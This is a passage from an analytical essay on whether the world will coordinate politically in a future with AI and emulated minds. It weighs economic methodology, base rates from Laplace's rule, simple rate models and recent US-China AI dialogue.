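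Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, describes a less extreme outcome that he considers possible but unlikely. A few companies, mostly in the United States and China, would absorb much of the world economy and become closely tied to their governments. They could then punish a whole country by cutting off its access to AI. This outcome depends on how hard it is for rivals to catch up, and it would leave at least two competing centres of power.

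Several countries might also advance at nearly the same time, as Assadi notes. If two countries of equal size follow the same growth path but one starts *L* months later, the leader's economy will be 2^(*L*/*d*) times as large as the other's, where *d* is the doubling time in months. With a four-month lead, the leader's economy would be 16 times as large if economies doubled every month, but only 1.26 times as large if they doubled every year. A short technical lead would therefore make a country dominant only if its economy grew very fast and other countries couldn't speed up by copying it.

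Even a country that could dominate the world might not want to risk a war over it. Assadi quotes the researcher Ben Garfinkel's argument that wealth makes people more satisfied with what they have. Suppose that a person's satisfaction is the logarithm of their wealth *W*, in multiples of a subsistence income, and that death counts as zero. They would accept a risk of death *r* to double their wealth only if

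*r* < ln 2 / ln(2*W*)

At ten times subsistence they would accept a risk of up to 23 percent, and at a thousand times subsistence only 9 percent. This lower tolerance for risk might restrain rich rulers who wanted comfort, but it would do little to restrain those who wanted as many stars as they could get.

### Attempts to coordinate on AI in late 2026

The United States and China agreed to renew talks on AI safety at a summit in Beijing in May 2026. The first of these took place in September during trade negotiations, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times (*China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). The two governments then announced a continuing dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents (ChinaTechNews.com, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). In November, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the new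 dialogue was under way (Sputnik, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026).

Both governments are therefore willing to talk, but neither measure limits what they can build. A communication channel could help with private information, for example by letting one government explain that an AI had attacked a foreign network by accident, but it would not help with commitment. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow 2026) reports that former officials value the talks partly for what Washington can learn about China's advances and vulnerabilities. That gives China a good reason to say little. A few months of talks also provide very little evidence about what governments will want in a few centuries.

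Companies that agreed to slow down together might violate laws against cartels, even if their restraint benefited the public. This would hinder agreements between companies more than treaties between governments, which can change their own laws. Forecasters also have no reason to expect today's competition law to survive into the distant future.

The number of competitors may be a more serious problem. The best models that anyone can download, many of them made by Chinese companies, are only some months behind the leading models. An agreement between the few leading companies would leave out developers who could soon match what those companies have today.

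The gap could widen if the leaders' AIs speed up their own research, and its current size is weak evidence about who will have the most chips and factories in 2100, let alone 2500. But for now, the narrow gap makes dominance by one company less likely. It also makes worldwide limits harder to enforce, because people who have already downloaded a model can keep running it after a treaty bans it.

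## Who bears the burden of proof

Better verification might make coordination easier, while a close race between many AI developers might make it harder. When the evidence is this mixed, a forecaster's conclusion depends heavily on their starting assumption. Some economists would reply that a starting assumption doesn't have to be true.

### Does an assumption have to be realistic?

Milton Friedman argued in 1953 that economists should judge a theory by its predictions and not by how realistic its assumptions are. For example, the standard formula for a falling object ignores the air. It accurately predicts how long a compact ball takes to fall from a roof, but not how long a feather takes. The air pressure is the same for both, so we have to compare the predictions with what happens to learn where the formula works. Friedman thought economists could treat firms as if they calculated the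 most profitable price, so long as the predictions were good enough.

By this standard, a forecaster could assume that the world will not coordinate if doing so led to accurate forecasts. But nobody can yet check a forecast about the year 2500. Caamaño Alegre's *Controversies on the Empirical Significance of Auxiliary Assumptions* (2020) explains that Friedman also allowed a theory to be tested by predicting past events that the person using it doesn't know about. Someone who knew no recent history and assumed that states never restrain themselves would do fairly well on greenhouse gases but badly on CFCs and on the number of countries with nuclear weapons. A forecaster therefore still has to work out which of these cases ems would resemble.

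Accurate predictions can also come from a bad theory. Caamaño Alegre gives an example from the economist Tony Lawson. If all polar bears eat snow, and all snow-eaters are white, then all polar bears are white. The conclusion may be true, but the argument doesn't explain why polar bears are white. Similarly, em wages might fall to subsistence because a world government wanted cheap labour. A forecaster who assumed there would be no such government would be right about wages but could be badly wrong about whether colonists were free to leave the solar system.

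### Three meanings of "no global coordination"

The philosopher Alan Musgrave replied in *‘Unreal Assumptions’ in Economic Theory* (1981) that Friedman had failed to distinguish three kinds of assumption. Suppose an economist writes "assume that the budget is balanced". This could mean that an unbalanced budget would make no detectable difference (a negligibility assumption), that the theory applies only when the budget is balanced (a domain assumption), or that the economist will ignore imbalances for now and deal with them later (a heuristic assumption).

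"No global coordination" can have the same three meanings.

| Kind of assumption | What it means here | What the forecaster owes the reader |
|---|---|---|
| Negligibility | Any coordination that happens will hardly change the result | Evidence that the likely forms of coordination would not affect it |
| Domain | The forecast applies only if the world does not coordinate | The probability of such a world, or a warning that the forecast doesn't include one |
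| Heuristic | The analysis leaves out coordination as a first step | A later step that puts it back |

A short formula shows why the difference matters. Let *q* be the probability that the world fails to coordinate, *x* the chance that em wages fall to subsistence if it fails, and *y* the chance that they fall even if it succeeds. The overall chance of subsistence wages is

*qx* + (1 − *q*)*y*

With invented values of 0.6 for *q*, 0.9 for *x* and 0.3 for *y*, this comes to 0.66. A reader who mistook the 0.9 for the overall forecast would overestimate the chance of subsistence wages by more than a third. If coordination has a negligible effect, *x* and *y* are almost equal and the forecaster hardly needs to know *q*. A forecaster who makes a domain assumption estimates only *x*, while one who makes a heuristic assumption starts with *x* and still has to estimate *q* and *y*.

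Scientists sometimes have good reason to change from one kind of assumption to another. Caamaño Alegre describes how Newton at first treated the planets' pull on each other as too small to matter. When astronomers' observations improved, he kept the simple calculation as a first approximation and worked on the corrections. Musgrave suspected that economists under criticism often make such changes without anyone noticing, turning a negligibility assumption into a domain assumption and then into a heuristic one.

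This could easily happen with ems. A forecaster says that wages will fall whatever governments do. A critic points out that governments could ban copying, and the forecaster replies that the scenario assumes lightly regulated markets. When the critic asks how likely such markets are, the forecaster calls the scenario a useful starting point. Each reply is reasonable, but the forecaster has replaced a prediction with a hypothetical scenario.

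Hanson's 2008 chapter combines two of these meanings. Its predictions apply only if colonists are uncoordinated, which is a domain assumption, but he also offers the analysis as a baseline for comparison even if his assumptions are badly wrong. His more recent forecast, that em wages will fall if regulation allows it, uses only a domain assumption.

The philosopher Uskali Mäki adds in *The truth of false idealizations in modeling* that whether a factor is negligible depends on what the forecast is for. Ignoring foreign trade does less harm in a forecast of American inflation than in one of Finnish inflation, because trade matters less to the American economy. It also does less harm if central bankers need only a rough figure. A world government that controlled departures from Earth but left labour markets alone would be negligible for a forecast of wages but decisive for a forecast of colonization.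 A forecaster therefore needs to defend the assumption separately for each prediction.

Mäki also separates claims about the world from claims about how researchers work. Ignoring foreign trade may make a problem easier to solve, help students or get a paper into a particular journal, but these facts about economists can't show that trade is unimportant. The same applies to Hanson's point that lightly regulated markets are easier to analyse. If a forecaster promises to add governments later, readers can't yet tell whether anyone will do so.

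There is still a good case for leaving things out of a model. Caamaño Alegre describes an example from Mäki, Johann Heinrich von Thünen's model of farming around a single isolated city. Because the model ignores rivers, mountains and other cities, it shows clearly how the cost of transport affects what farmers grow. Hanson's em economy could be useful in the same way, as a study of what cheap copying does to wages. But Mäki warns that an economist who leaves out institutions may resemble a biologist who leaves out the heart. I think governments are too important to leave out of a forecast of whether em wages will stay low for long.

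### How the starting date changes the odds

A forecaster who needs a value for *q* will probably look for a base rate, and the result will depend on the reference class. The future world order could be classed with past treaties, cartels, empires or technologies, and these classes give very different odds.

In *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale in Machine Learning*, Roth and Tolbert (2025) distinguish the problem of estimating one probability from that of estimating many at once, and argue that statistical methods can help with the second. An insurer, for instance, can adjust its categories when it sees which drivers have accidents. But a forecaster can't make thousands of predictions about the world's government and see which reference class works best, because there is only one world.

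Even a very simple question shows the problem. How likely is a world state in the next thousand years, given that there has never been one? Laplace's rule of succession offers an answer. Suppose that each century has the same unknown chance of producing a world state, and that every value of this chance from 0 to 1 is equally likely to begin with. After *N* centuries without one, the rule gives a chance of (*N* + 1)/(*N* + 2) that the next century won't produce one either. Multiplying the chances for the next *m* centuries gives

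(*N* + 1)/(*N* + 2) × (*N* + 2)/(*N* + 3) × … × (*N* + *m*)/(*N* + *m* + 1)

Nearly everything cancels, so the chance of at least one world state in that time is

1 − (*N* + 1)/(*N* + *m* + 1)

The first large states formed about 50 centuries ago. If a forecaster starts counting then, *N* is 50 and the chance of a world state in the next ten centuries is 16 percent. But nobody could have governed the whole world before messages could cross it quickly. If the forecaster starts with worldwide communication, about two centuries ago, the chance is 77 percent. The rule gives even odds that a world state will take at least another 51 centuries to form in the first case, and at least another three in the second.

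Most of this gap comes from a flaw in the rule. *Limitations of Laplace’s rule of succession* points out that the rule gives any new event a 50 percent chance of happening in the first period. In 2003 it would have given the Gherkin, a new London office tower, a 50 percent chance of collapsing within a year. The essay recommends choosing a more sensible first figure from similar cases or common sense. If that figure is 1/*M*, the chance of a world state in the next *m* centuries becomes

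*m* / (*N* + *M* + *m* − 1)

In the table, the last column uses an invented chance of 2 percent for the first century, which makes *M* equal to 50.

| When counting starts | *N* | Laplace's rule | With 2 percent for the first century |
|---|---|---|---|
| First large states | 50 | 16% | 9% |
| Worldwide communication | 2 | 77% | 16% |

With the lower first figure, the starting date matters much less. Of course, the forecaster now has to defend the 2 percent.

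The choice of time unit matters too. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule*, imagine a region that has had no earthquakes for a decade. Treating the decade as one trial gives a 67 percent chance that the next decade will also have none. Treating it as ten separate years gives 52 percent. They propose a formula that doesn't depend on the unit. After *T* years without an event, the chance of none in the next *t* years is *T*/(*T* + *t*). For a world state, the formula gives 17 and 83 percent instead of 16 and 77. But they warn that it is also a poor guide when the period of observation is short and there are other reasons to expect a long wait. Both conditions may well apply to the 83 percent estimate.

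A forecaster could also count something other than time. A report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, on when AI might match human abilities considers counting each doubling of the computing power used to develop AI as a trial. For a world state, each serious attempt to conquer or unite the world might be a trial. If, to invent some numbers, six attempts had failed and two more were made in the next thousand years, Laplace's rule would give a 22 percent chance that at least one of the two would succeed. The forecaster would have to decide which past attempts, such as Napoleon's, were serious enough to count.

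Neither 16 nor 77 percent is a forecast. The lower figure comes from counting the centuries when worldwide rule was impossible as evidence that it is unlikely now. The higher one leaves out everything that earlier empires showed about the difficulty of ruling distant rivals. Both are calculated as if the chance were the same in every century, although weapons, communications and AI may change it a great deal. Both also count only a world state as a success, even if it lasts just a week, so a treaty that lasts a thousand years would be a failure.

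### If coordination comes and goes

A world state might form and then collapse, so a forecaster needs to know how long coordination lasts as well as how likely it is to begin. The simple model below illustrates this with invented rates.

Suppose the world is always in one of two states, coordinated or competitive. If it is competitive, coordination forms at a rate *a* per year. If it is coordinated, coordination collapses at a rate *b*. In the long run, the world spends a share of its time coordinated equal to

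*a* / (*a* + *b*)

If *a* is 0.1 percent and *b* is 0.5 percent, competitive periods last 1,000 years on average and coordinated ones last 200. The world is therefore coordinated for 200 years in every 1,200, or 17 percent of the time.

The long-run share is a poor guide to the near future. If the world starts out competitive, the chance that it is coordinated after *t* years is

*a* / (*a* + *b*) × (1 − *e*^(−(*a* + *b*)*t*))

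With the same rates, the chance that the world is coordinated is only about 4 percent after 50 years, and it takes about 500 years to reach 16 percent. Even if *b* were zero, so that coordination never collapsed, the chance after 50 years would be only about 5 percent. If ems arrive within about 50 years, a forecaster should care much more about *a* than about how long a world order would last.

Either state might also become permanent. If coordination lasts forever once it forms and competition locks in at a rate *c*, the result is the same race as the earlier one between a singleton and escaping colonists. Coordination wins with probability

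*a* / (*a* + *c*)

If *a* is 0.1 percent and *c* is 0.02 percent, this is 83 percent. So the world could stay competitive for many centuries and still probably end up coordinated.

But a new world order might collapse before it had time to make itself permanent. If a coordinated world becomes permanent at a rate *d*, and collapses at the rate *b* until then, only a share *d*/(*b* + *d*) of attempts succeed. Coordination then wins with probability

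*ad* / (*ad* + *c*(*b* + *d*))

With *b* at 0.5 percent and *d* at 0.1 percent, the 83 percent falls to 45 percent.

The main disagreements about coordination are largely about the size of these rates.

| Rate | Reasons to think it is high | Reasons to think it is low |
|---|---|---|
| *a*, coordination forms | States have grown larger, and better verification could help rivals trust each other | Inspections expose secrets, and states may not keep promises once they are stronger |
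| *b*, coordination collapses | Cartels and empires have rarely lasted, and a single world culture might stop adapting | A world state would have no foreign enemies, and AI might keep institutions stable |
| *c*, competition locks in | Distant colonists could escape control, and people might come to prefer a competitive world | A government could control departures before colonization begins |

Bostrom's view that a singleton will probably form and might last indefinitely requires that *a* be larger than *c*, and that *b* be small or fall quickly. Hanson's dispersal argument is about *c*, while his more recent argument that civilizations decay is about *b*. Bostrom and Hanson could agree about one rate and still disagree about the final outcome.

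Real rates would not stay constant. For example, *c* is close to zero today because nobody can leave the solar system yet, but it might rise quickly once people can. A forecaster who puts one number on each rate makes the same simplification as Laplace's rule, but at least the reader can see which number to dispute.

### Should sceptics of coordination have to prove their case?

In a court, the burden of proof determines who loses if the evidence is inconclusive. A forecaster doesn't have to declare a winner and can say that coordination has a 30 percent chance. Assigning the burden to one side therefore sets a starting probability without stating it.

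The best argument for putting the burden of proof on those who expect coordination is that things usually stay much as they are. *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* (Gardner and Tetlock, 2011) describes a study by Tetlock in which about 280 experts made some 28,000 predictions about politics and economics. On average, the experts did slightly worse than a simple rule that predicted more of the same. That rule would predict no world government, since none exists now.

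The study asked about matters such as inflation and elections, where forecasts can be checked within years. A rule that works for the next election may fail over a thousand years. The meaning of "more of the same" is also unclear here, because a forecaster could just as well assume that states will keep growing, as they long have, or that the present restraint on cloning people will last.

Another argument is that a few holdouts may be enough to keep competition going, as in the copying example. This is a good reason to doubt that coordination will exist at any particular time, but the argument is much weaker over long periods if coordination can become permanent.

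People who predict competition often make many detailed claims that depend on it, which is a reason to ask them for more proof. Caamaño Alegre describes the philosopher Nancy Cartwright's complaint that some economic models, including one with around sixteen assumptions, need so many that their results may not hold outside the model. If sixteen independent assumptions each had a 90 percent chance of being true, the chance that all of them were true would be about 19 percent. The same criticism applies to a detailed account of life under a world government.

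*Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, an essay about a different forecast, criticises Hanson for extending economic trends without a rule for when this is legitimate. Its author would rather reason from causes. For example, you would not use past growth rates to work out whether a huge bomb could kill everyone. A commenter who appears to be Hanson replies that the author calls these estimates arbitrary but offers no other basis for making them. A critic who rejects an estimate should offer another one, even if it is a wide range, but the lack of an alternative doesn't make the original estimate more reliable.

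I think the burden of proof should grow with a forecaster's confidence, whichever side they take. A forecaster who starts from even odds needs evidence that favours one outcome 9 to 1 to become 90 percent confident, and 99 to 1 to become 99 percent confident. Someone who gives coordination a 1 percent chance therefore needs much more evidence than someone who gives it 30 percent. Even odds are a bad starting point for an outcome as specific as a world government by 2100, so a forecaster should start lower and explain why.

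Gardner and Tetlock give another reason to distrust a single default assumption. Experts who applied one big idea to many subjects did worse than random guessing, while those who used several methods and often changed direction did somewhat better. The difference was modest, and the study did not test million-year forecasts, but the result still counts against using either competition or coordination to answer every question about the future.

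### When prediction and policy need different baselines

During the Second World War, the economist Kenneth Arrow found that the US Army's month-long weather forecasts were worthless. As Gardner and Tetlock tell the story, his superiors replied that the commanding general knew this but needed the forecasts "for planning purposes". Planners do need some picture of the future even when they can't predict it, but it is a mistake to treat that picture as the most likely outcome.

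A government may reasonably prepare for something it doesn't expect. Suppose that preparing for subsistence wages costs 1 and would prevent a loss of 20 if wages fell that low. Preparing is worthwhile if the chance of that happening is more than 5 percent, so a government that was 80 percent sure that a treaty would keep wages up should still prepare. Gardner and Tetlock compare the 2011 earthquake in Christchurch, New Zealand, which killed 185 people, with a somewhat larger one in Haiti the year before, which killed hundreds of thousands. New Zealand had not predicted its earthquake, but it had constructed buildings to withstand one.

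Deciding whether to seek a treaty requires a different probability. The government needs to compare the chance of success with and without its own efforts. If a treaty would be worth 50 times what negotiations cost, they are worthwhile if they raise that chance by more than two percentage points. A baseline without new coordination is useful for this comparison even if the government expects to succeed. A forecast that gives coordination a 60 percent chance may already assume that governments will work hard for it. If they took the forecast as a reason to stop, it would be too optimistic.

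Pessimistic forecasts can also affect what happens. Gardner and Tetlock imagine an Egyptian deciding whether to join a protest in Cairo in 2011. Going is dangerous if few others go and much safer if nearly everyone does, so people's choices depend on what they expect others to do. Governments face a similar choice when a treaty works only if most of them join. If they all accept failure as the default, they may cause it. This risk is smaller where one dominant power can impose a rule, as Britain largely did in suppressing the slave trade.

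Caution doesn't always favour coordination, however. A permanent and oppressive world government could be worse than subsistence wages, so a government that plans for bad outcomes should prepare for both. It might prefer treaties that expire to institutions that nobody can undo. Gardner and Tetlock recommend decentralised decisions and many small experiments, because nobody can see far ahead. This is good advice when the results of an experiment arrive before its effects spread. It is less useful in the earlier example, where the one region that permits copying produces almost all of the world's output within a year.
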